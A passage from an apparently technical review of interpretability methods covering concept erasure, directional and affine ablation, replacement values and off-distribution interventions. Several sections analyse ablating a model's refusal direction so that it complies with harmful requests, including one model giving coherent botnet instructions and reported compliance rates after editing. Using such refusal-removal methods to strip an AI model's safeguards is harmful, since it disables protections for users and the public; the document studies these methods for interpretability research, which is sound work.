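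Their example is a classifier that predicts people's professions and ignores gender. Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes profession, the second encodes gender, and the classifier uses only the sign of the first. A perfect gender probe would have the direction (0, 1), but profession and gender correlate in the training data, so the trained probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Take two people with the same profession and different genders, (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projecting out the probe's direction turns them into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The classifier, which ignored gender before the ablation, now assigns them different professions because their genders differ.

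Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use a particular concept. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and was trained not to use the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing that concept with iterative nullspace projection should not have affected the classifier's accuracy. But whenever negation and contradiction correlated in the data used for the removal, accuracy fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

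Comparison with matched random subspaces doesn't catch this error, because random directions have no special connection to the correlated feature. LEACE doesn't avoid it either, because it has to change every feature that correlates with the variable in the data to bring that correlation to zero. A better safeguard is to collect examples in which the variable varies independently of the features likely to correlate with it. Kumar and colleagues also suggest testing the removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept, to check that it doesn't harm the classifier.

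### Information that linear probes miss

Erasure can also leave behind information that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose the activations for one class are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and for the other (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so no linear classifier can get a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess, and LEACE would change nothing. But the product of the two entries is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so a non-linear classifier can separate them perfectly. A transformer's feed-forward layers are non-linear, so the model could in principle separate them too.

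This happens with real data too. *Null It Out* reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at reading gender from word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still read it with 85.0% accuracy. Jiang tried non-linear probes and found that they gained at most 0.75 percentage points over linear ones at the key layers. But Jiang ran these probes on intact activations, where the linear probes were already above 99%, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a second, non-linear copy of the information.

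Methods for erasing non-linear information exist, but their guarantees are limited. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept becomes harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions, which again risks deleting other information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that their method can prevent any reader from recovering the concept, but only if the concept is statistically independent of everything else in the activation and training succeeds perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can prevent all recovery in general without destroying other information, because a network could in theory store a variable in encrypted form.

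### What a refit test settles

The refit test is most useful in combination with the change in behaviour.

| New probe | Behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Still reads the variable | Unchanged | The model can do without this direction on these prompts. It may still need the variable. |
| Still reads the variable | Worse | The model depends on something the ablation removed or disturbed. It may or may not need the variable. |
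| At chance | Unchanged | The model can do without linearly readable information about the variable at this layer. |
| At chance | Worse | The model probably needs the variable, if random subspaces do little damage and correlated features are not to blame. |

When a new probe succeeds after ablation, the ablation result can still support a claim that the direction was necessary, though not that the variable was. Jiang's view that it can't support any claim about necessity is too broad. The drop in clarifying questions that Jalal-Kamali measured is evidence that the ablated direction was mostly necessary for asking them, regardless of what a new probe could recover afterwards.

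Erasure is designed to make probes fail, so a probe that performs at chance afterward is no evidence that the model uses the variable. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 language models represent whether an answer is correct. They found the signal in 2 to 8 dimensions, erased it, and concluded that it was necessary because a probe could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probe's failure shows only that the probe needed those dimensions. Their steering experiment, which shifted the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points, is better evidence that the models use them.

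*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses separate examples to fit the eraser, train the new probe and test it, so that the eraser can't succeed merely by fitting the test examples. It also explains that a variable stays readable when an edit weakens a component instead of deleting it, because if the edit halves the component, a new probe can double its weight on that component.

A new probe at the ablated layer can't detect information that the network recovers in later layers, as BERT did with part of speech, so the test has to cover those layers too.

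## Which value replaces the removed component

Even when a projection removes the information completely, the activation still has a component along *r*, whose value is now 0. Later layers multiply this 0 by the same weights as any other number. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to write something in its place. If behaviour then changes, the cause may be the loss of the old value or the presence of the new one.

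Zeroing a component sometimes amounts to deleting it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that an attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so zeroing that output is equivalent to removing the head. But the later layers were trained with the head in place, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state.

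### Five replacement values

The usual alternatives all start with the same projection and then add back some amount of *r*.

| Ablation | Formula | New component along *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | x′ = x − r(r·x) | 0 |
| Mean | x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ) | That of the average activation μ |
| Resample | x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·z) | That of the activation z on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·w) | That of the activation w on an edited version of the same prompt |
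| Optimal | x′ = x − r(r·x) + kr | The constant k that changes the model's predictions least, on average |

Counterfactual ablation is noising along a single direction, with the edited prompt as the corrupted one. In the Mary-and-John task, the edited prompt changes only the names in the sentence. For optimal ablation, the researcher searches for *k* by gradient descent.

### An example with two classes

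Suppose the average component along *r* is 8 for harmless requests and 12 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class and equal numbers of both in the dataset. Suppose also that a later unit, which the model needs to write coherent text, is on whenever the component exceeds 5. The unit is on for practically every request, so it does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

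Zero ablation switches this coherence unit off on every input, while mean ablation sets the component to 10, which leaves the unit on. Both completely remove the difference between the classes, because every request ends up with the same component. A researcher who used zero ablation would see the model break down and might conclude that it relies on harmfulness, while one who used mean ablation would see no change and might conclude that it doesn't. Both results depend on whether the coherence unit stays on, not on the difference between the classes.

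If the model also has a refusal unit that turns on when the component exceeds 10, the unit is on for about 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, so it does use the difference. Zero ablation turns the unit off for every request, which in effect steers the model toward treating harmful requests as harmless. The ablation has this effect only because zero is below the threshold. If all the numbers were lower by 20, with averages of −12 and −8 and a threshold of −10, zero ablation would remove the same information but make the model refuse every request.

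The other replacements have different effects again:

| Replacement | New component | Coherence unit (above 5) | Refusal unit (above 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 8 or 12 | On | On for harmful requests |
| Zero | 0 | Off | Off |
| Mean | 10 | On | At its threshold for every request |
| Resample | About 8 or 12, at random | On | On for half the requests in each class |
| Counterfactual, from the other class | About 12 or 8 | On | On for harmless requests |

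*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places replacement values on a single scale, where 1 is the input's own value and −1 is the value of its counterpart in the other class. On this scale, replacing the component with zero would fall at −5 for a typical harmful request.

### Deletion and spoofing

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways replacing a value can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the input that the model would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input like a different one, as when the refusal unit above treats a harmful request as harmless. The false information can also conflict with the rest of the activation, so that the model treats the input in a way it never treated any input in training, as when the coherence unit switches off.

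They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information were missing, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%, and its loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, so its loss is infinite, and most of that loss comes from the false information.

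Li and Janson want to measure how well a model could perform without a component. They compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, and call the average difference the ablation loss gap. Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that gives the smallest gap. They prove that no replacement independent of the current input can give a smaller one.

Let *g*(*a*) be the gap when every input gets the constant *a*. If a method draws its values at random, its gap is the average of *g*(*a*) over those values, and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. Suppose resampling inserts 8 half the time, with a gap of 3, and 12 half the time, with a gap of 1. Its overall gap is 2, so always inserting 12 would lower it to 1. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so neither can have a lower gap than the best constant. This proof doesn't cover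 counterfactual ablation, because a value from an edited prompt depends on the original prompt and may still carry useful information about it.

The best constant, like the other values the proof covers, carries no information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any gap above the optimal one entirely to spoofing. They measured the gaps for all 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation and 17.7% of the gap under resample ablation. By this measure, the inserted value accounted for about eight ninths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation and two thirds under mean ablation.

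The choice of replacement value also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as the reference because an edited prompt that shares most of its words with the original is less likely to produce conflicting information. The optimal ablation ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

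These figures are for whole heads and blocks, and the share for a single direction could be quite different. Optimal ablation has weaknesses too. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, any constant may distort the model's later computation to some extent. The search could also find a value that activates a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task, making the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

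In the two-class example, optimal ablation gives sensible results for both units. Any constant well above 5 leaves the coherence unit on, so its gap is almost zero. The refusal unit still has a gap because no single constant produces the correct refusal behavior for both classes, and this gap reflects a real dependence on the difference between the classes.

### Affine concept editing

For refusal, an obvious alternative to zero is the average component on harmless requests. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that directional ablation assumes without justification that a behaviour is absent at the origin, where all entries are zero. They object that typical activations are often far from the origin, and that most behaviours are typically present to some degree. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and they think directional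 ablation leaves out the constant.

Their method, affine concept editing, replaces the component with the harmless average and then adds a chosen amount of the difference in means:

x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ₀) + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₀ is the mean activation on harmless requests, μ₁ is the mean on harmful ones, and *r* is the unit vector along μ₁ − μ₀. In the example, α = 0 sets every component along *r* to 8, and α = 1 sets it to 12. Both values leave the coherence unit on, and α alone determines whether the refusal unit is on.

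This is deliberate spoofing, since a harmful request gets the component of a typical harmless one. But it is also close to the test for mediation, which checks whether giving a request the other class's component changes refusal accordingly. Zero ablation can serve as that test only if harmless requests happen to have a component near zero.

Marshall and colleagues tried affine editing on ten models, intervening at one layer near the middle of each. Llama 3 8B's refusals still depended partly on the prompt under plain steering, but mostly on α under affine editing. They also asked RWKV v5, a recurrent model, to create a botnet. When they projected out the refusal direction, it produced a string of numbers and word fragments. With affine editing at α = 0, it began to give coherent instructions.

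The nonsense in RWKV shows that zero can be a bad replacement, but not that it usually is. Arditi and colleagues got coherent harmful answers from zero ablation in 13 transformers. Control over refusal was also imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, refusal became nearly independent of the prompt only at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, somewhat beyond the two class averages. LEACE, which also measures activations relative to their mean, did not improve control in preliminary tests and often made it worse.

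### Later tests of zero against the harmless mean

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, compared the two edits on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that neither was consistently better. In one set of runs, Gemma 2 9B complied with 46% of harmful requests after zero ablation and 78% after affine editing, while Qwen2.5 72B complied with 89% after zero ablation and 57% after affine editing. But they applied zero ablation at every layer and affine editing at only one, so the number of layers could explain some of these differences. They also found that adding more of the refusal direction to models with weak safety training did not steadily increase refusal, which is a problem for both the linear and the affine picture. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that both edits were among the strongest for refusal.

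*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same layer, the last one, for every method in eight models. At that layer, ablation adds a fixed vector to the token scores, scaled by the cosine between the activation and *r*. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average cosine was −0.28 for harmless requests and 0.32 for harmful ones. Zero ablation sets the cosine to zero, about halfway between these averages, so it moved harmful requests only part of the way to the harmless average and moved harmless requests towards the harmful one. After ablation, the model still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and 44% of its answers to harmless requests changed substantially.

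In Gemma 2 9B, zero ablation made half the outputs degenerate into repetition, such as "Here Here Here". Replacing the component with its mean over harmless requests almost eliminated the repetition. So did a method that Dang and Ngo propose, which changes the direction instead of the replacement value. They remove from *r* the part that points along the average harmless activation. Harmless requests then have an average component of about zero along the new direction, so zero ablation is about the same as mean ablation.

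A toy example shows how this differs from affine editing. Suppose the average harmless activation is (10, 0) and *r* is (0.6, 0.8), so the average harmless component is 6. One harmless request has the activation (12, 0), with a component of 7.2. Affine editing reduces the component to 6, which changes the activation to (11.28, −0.96), even though the original activation differed from the average only in size. Removing the part of *r* shared with the average harmless activation and rescaling leaves the direction (0, 1). The request has a component of 0 along this direction, so ablation does not affect it.

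In the three models where *r* overlapped most with the harmless average, the share of harmless answers rewritten by affine editing was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than the share rewritten by the centred direction. Compared with zero ablation, the centred direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 57% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 34% to 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the other six models, it changed compliance by at most 2.6 points. Setting the component to zero was therefore a serious mistake in some models but made little difference to refusal in others, at least at the last layer, where researchers don't usually intervene.

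Dang and Ngo also found that a collapse can look like a successful ablation. On 120 collapsed outputs from Gemma 2 9B, one standard classifier labeled 1.7% harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labeled 98.3% harmful. Siu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, so any collapsed text in their experiments may have counted as compliance.

### When the choice matters

Replacing a component with zero or with its mean gives similar results if the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units that respond most to grammatical errors in seven families of models. In five of them, mean activations were close to zero, and the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where means often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found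 little difference between the methods when it removed five attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B. The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 with zero and 36.3 with the mean, a difference within the variation between runs.

Before ablating a direction, a researcher can check whether zero is far from the usual components by comparing the mean component, *r*·μ, with their spread. In the two-class example, the mean is 10 and the overall standard deviation is about 2.2, so zero is about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, and no ordinary input has a component near it.

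The effect of the replacement value also depends on the type of experiment. When *Through the Looking Glass* replaced the parts of a model that a prediction needed, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points. When it kept only those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling. The 33% is misleading because zeroing everything else also removes the components that suppress the prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find backup heads in GPT-2 small by ranking its attention heads by the effect of ablating each one. The ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation, where guessing would score 0.5.

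### When the mean misleads

Li and Janson explain that the mean is the best constant under squared error if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component, but can be arbitrarily bad otherwise. Suppose a later unit computes the square of the component's distance from 10. In the two-class example, its output averages 5 for both harmless and harmful requests, so it doesn't distinguish them. Mean ablation sets the component to 10 and the unit's output to 0, and anything that depends on this unit may fail. The best constants here are about 7.8 and 12.2, which both give an output of 5.

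However, few real requests have a component near 10. The average of two separate groups can lie in the gap between them, and a value from that gap can be as unusual an input for the later layers as zero. It can even activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Resampling avoids this by using a value from a real request, but that value may not fit the rest of the activation.

The mean also depends on the reference dataset, which is the set of inputs the researcher averages over. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference dataset. In the Mary-and-John task, researchers often take the replacement values from sentences with the same template but different names. The ablation then removes information about names but keeps what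 the sentences have in common, such as their grammar. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it.

Prompt length can also affect the replacement value. Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each token position, but pooled the later positions. Without pooling, the average at the last position of the longest prompt would have been that prompt's own activation, so ablation would have left it unchanged.

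The result of a refusal experiment can depend on the reference dataset. In the example, averaging over harmless requests gives 8, which switches the refusal unit off. Averaging over harmful requests gives 12, and the model keeps refusing, even though its refusals depend entirely on this direction. A dataset with 60% harmful requests gives 10.4 and leaves the refusal unit on, while one with 40% gives 9.6 and switches it off. If the average over ordinary web text were 3, using it would switch off the coherence unit as well.

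Optimal ablation has the same weakness. If researchers search for the best constant using only harmful requests, they will get a value near 12 that preserves refusal, and the direction will seem not to matter. The data has to include both classes, whether it is used to compute a mean or to find the best constant.

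## Activations the model would never produce by itself

Choosing a better constant does not always help, because a value that is ordinary by itself may never occur together with the rest of the activation. Suppose the activations for some concept are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred at zero, and a researcher ablates the horizontal direction. The mean horizontal component is 0, so mean ablation and zero ablation do the same thing. Both move (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), inside the circle, and (1, 0) to the centre. Only the top and bottom points stay in place. About 71% of the activations end up more than 0.1 from the circle, where the model never produces activations.

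No other constant does much better. Setting the horizontal component to 0.6 leaves an activation on the circle only if its vertical component is 0.8 or −0.8. Resampling can combine the horizontal component of (1, 0) with the vertical component of (0, 1), which gives (1, 1), a point 1.41 from the centre. Activations off the circle are off-distribution, meaning unlike any the model produces on ordinary inputs. Training adjusted the later layers only to activations that do occur, so there is little reason to expect those layers to respond sensibly to others. Such an ablation is a form of spoofing, in which the later layers receive a false combination of values that may each be normal.

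In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven days of the week form a rough circle in calendar order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered the model from one day to another. Steering along the curve moved probability through the neighbouring days in order, but steering in a straight line through the interior made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight lines, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day. The average distance from the model's natural outputs was 0.93 for straight lines and 0.34 for the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure with number predictions. Steering in a straight line from activations for a bell curve centred on 300 towards those for one centred on 700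 produced predictions around 500 with far too wide a spread.

But a model sometimes does produce activations inside a circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave the same model sentences that hedge between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence committed to one day. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius. Most of that scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together, and subtracting the shift reduced it to 0.23. Whether a point inside the circle is unusual for the model can therefore depend on the context, so a researcher has to check this on varied text rather than assume it from a plot that shows a clean circle.

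### How often interventions leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that mixing coordinates from two activations can produce an impossible state even if the natural activations fill the whole disc, since (1, 1) lies outside the disc as well as off the circle. They also prove a general theorem that exchanging coordinates always gives a natural activation only if every combination of individually possible values is also possible. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

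Projection needs weaker conditions to keep activations natural, because it always sets the component along *r* to the same value, zero. If natural activations fill a disc centred at zero, removing the horizontal component moves each one closer to the centre, so it stays in the disc. But correlations between entries can still make the result unnatural. If natural activations lie close to the diagonal from (−10, −10) to (10, 10), projecting out the first entry turns (10, 10) into (0, 10), which is far from the diagonal. Comparing the mean component with zero would not reveal this problem, because the average activation is (0, 0). Detecting it requires checking how the component along *r* varies with the rest of the activation.

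Grant and colleagues also measured the shift for three common methods. The first added a difference in means to activations in Llama 3 8B. The second replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned features. The third was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions along which swapping components between two prompts makes the model give the other prompt's answer. They compared natural and altered activations by earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points of one set have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural set than a comparison sample of natural activations was. Difference-in-means and DAS interventions can cause this shift even when they change the model's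 answers as intended.

### Harmless shifts and hidden pathways

An off-distribution activation does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. If the next layer uses only the first entry of an activation, changing the second entry does not affect the output. Grant and colleagues use the term "behavioural null space" for the set of changes that have no effect on the output when applied to any natural activation. They consider these changes harmless to claims about the overall computation. In a related case, a layer responds only to the sign of a component. Changing that component from 2 to 5 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

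Other shifts switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in the given context but affects the output under an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts activations into classes A and B. One of its units is active only when

*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄ > 0

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The hidden unit's sum is 0, 0, −1 and −2 for these, so it is never active, and two other units identify class A. The mean of A minus the mean of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. The hidden unit is now active, the two units that normally identify class A are not, and the network answers A. The difference in means works here only through a unit that no natural input activates,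 but a researcher would conclude that it works through the network's usual mechanism for A. If the researcher moves the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, the hidden unit is inactive again and the answer is no longer A.

A researcher's test prompts can also fail to reveal a hidden pathway. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal normally produces a third answer, C, only when it exceeds 1. After the same intervention, the signal only needs to exceed 0.75. Tests with weaker signals would show nothing unusual, so an intervention that looks harmless on one set of prompts may not be harmless on another.

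A hidden pathway undermines claims about how the model normally produces an output, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

### The dispute over illusory directions

Before Grant's work, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can produce an "interpretability illusion". Their toy network takes a number *x*, computes the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output equals *x*. Only the third entry carries the signal to the output. They call the first entry disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

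The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) lies halfway between the disconnected entry and the dormant one. Patching replaces the component along a direction with its value on another input. The table gives the output for *x* = 4 after patching from *x* = 10. Makelov and colleagues work out the patching results, and the same arithmetic gives the results for directional ablation.

| Direction | Output after patching | Activation after ablation | Output after ablation |
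|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 4 | (0, 0, 4) | 4 |
| Second entry | 4 | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |
| Third entry | 10 | (4, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Halfway between first and second | 10 | (2, −2, 4) | 0 |

The halfway direction behaves exactly like the third entry in both experiments because its component comes from the first entry, and changing that component also changes the second. Ablation pushes the dormant second entry from 0 to −2, a value the network never produces on its own, and this cancels the genuine signal of 4. A researcher would conclude that the direction is necessary, even though the signal passes through the third entry, which ablation doesn't change.

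Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They used DAS to search a feed-forward layer for a direction that encodes which name comes first. The layer has 3,072 internal neurons but writes to a stream with only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activations are disconnected. Patching along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

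The corresponding reductions in the residual stream were 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, preferred the wrong name. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the final position has to pass through the residual stream there, so the signal cannot bypass the intervention. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking them with more than the final output.

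Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary along disconnected directions too, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the third entry of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching *x* = 1 from *x* = 5 along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original effect, so the correct direction fails the test.

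That figure depends on the vector's length. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to a unit vector, as patching along a direction requires, makes the output 5 again. But the test is still uninformative in the toy network, because the connected part of the halfway direction points the same way and also gives 5. A network with a single output has only one connected direction, so every direction that overlaps with it passes. The test can be informative in a real feed-forward layer, which has hundreds of connected directions, but it can't establish by itself which directions are genuine.

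Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. Patching the direction in the feed-forward layer changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything, and point out that a large relative change in preference can leave every answer the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that consistently removes nearly half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and it would probably not work on any others.

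The two groups still disagree about what counts as the model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard the pathway as a fact about how the network works, which a good method should discover. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's activations makes the halfway direction play the role of the third entry, so the algebra alone can't show which description is true. They rely instead on the boundaries between a transformer's components, which tend to do different jobs. Their experiment with random weights is hard to rebut if the question is what a model normally uses. A layer filled with random numbers has not learned to track the order of names, yet patching inside it can still change the model's answer.

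### A benchmark with planted pathways

Neither side could be certain which interventions in a real model worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding their own hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

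Each added unit has a threshold above the highest signal it receives on any benchmark prompt, so it stays inactive on all of them and doesn't change the model's answers. An intervention can push the signal over the threshold. Liu and Chen then repeat the intervention with the added units switched off. If the model gave the intended answer with the units on but gives the other answer with them off, they label the result a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patching, adding differences in means, and several forms of DAS.

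They first checked whether wrong-mechanism successes lie further from natural activations than genuine successes do. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 1, and two genuine ones score 2 and 0, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect measure gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Below 0.5, the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

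On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the type of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. A measure of distance to the local surface of natural activations did no better, and neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. These results weaken the case for keeping interventions close to real activations. Grant and colleagues had found that an added training penalty could reduce the shift caused by DAS without reducing its accuracy, but they warned that a smaller shift doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

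Liu and Chen's alternative looks at the later layers. For an intervention that makes the model answer "she", the test has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts where it answers "she", and record the range of each later feed-forward neuron, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Run the intervention and record how strongly the model prefers "she" to "he".
3. Repeat the intervention, but force each later neuron back into its recorded range, one layer after another.
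4. Subtract the new preference from the old one, and divide the loss by the model's typical preference on ordinary prompts.

If the preference drops from 4 to 1 and a typical preference is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. This means the part of the intervention's effect that relied on unusual activity was as large as a typical preference. A shift that no later neuron responds to scores 0. In a small synthetic network, distance thresholds that flagged 90% of the harmful shifts also flagged 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, while a corresponding threshold on the new score flagged none of the harmless shifts.

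The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 in the language models when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. High scores are easy to get here because the test does nearly the same thing as switching such a pathway off, and Liu and Chen call these cases sanity checks. The harder case spreads the pathway over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual. The test scored 0.39 to 0.70 in this case on the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's gender task. No method in the study reliably detected the wrong mechanism on that task.

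Searching for an effective direction made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible planted pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. But when they also prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, nearly all its remaining successes still used the planted pathway.

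### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show that an intervention can mislead, but not that it usually does, so Liu and Chen ran the same test on the original models and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1. For standard methods on GPT-2 and Pythia, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in any combination of model, task and method. They also tried to push DAS toward another route in Pythia-6.9B by excluding the genuine direction and the most variable one. DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, never with a score above 1. This suggests that the real signal extends over more directions than they had excluded.

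On Qwen2.5-7B, standard methods again gave almost no high scores. When Liu and Chen restricted DAS in this way, however, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. All of these high scores came from interventions at the final token. The neurons involved were also active on ordinary prompts, but the interventions drove them outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen treat these cases as candidates because the unmodified model has no pathway to switch off, and because later layers may respond to the forced values in ways that inflate the score.

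The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia also don't establish that wrong-mechanism successes are rare. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80 to 94% of these successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed inside. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway through attention. Reliance on neurons outside their ranges therefore appears rare with standard methods on these tasks, but reliance on abnormal combinations of neurons could be common and undetected.

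### From patching to projection

These studies test patching, steering and learned subspaces. They don't test projection, which researchers use to remove a refusal direction, but the same geometry applies because projection amounts to patching in a component of 0 along that direction. The two edits are identical if some natural input has a component of 0, but otherwise projection inserts a value that patching never would.

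Makelov and colleagues tested an intervention close to projection. They used *x* − *v*(*v*·*x*) to imitate ROME, a method that changes a fact in a model by editing one weight matrix. The formula matches directional ablation, except that *v* can have any length, so the edit may remove more or less than the whole component along *v*. In the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL, this intervention raised the probability of the false fact about as well as ROME did. Without the disconnected part of *v*, it had almost no effect. An intervention of this form can therefore work through a dormant pathway without a second prompt to copy from.

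The error rates from the patching experiments don't carry over to ablation. A patch succeeds when the model gives one particular answer, which random damage would rarely produce, but an ablation often counts as a success if a behaviour disappears, which many kinds of disruption can cause. An accuracy drop after projection therefore needs stronger controls for off-distribution effects than a successful patch does. The refusal result is less exposed to this problem because most ablated models gave coherent harmful answers. That makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a hidden pathway that leads to compliance.

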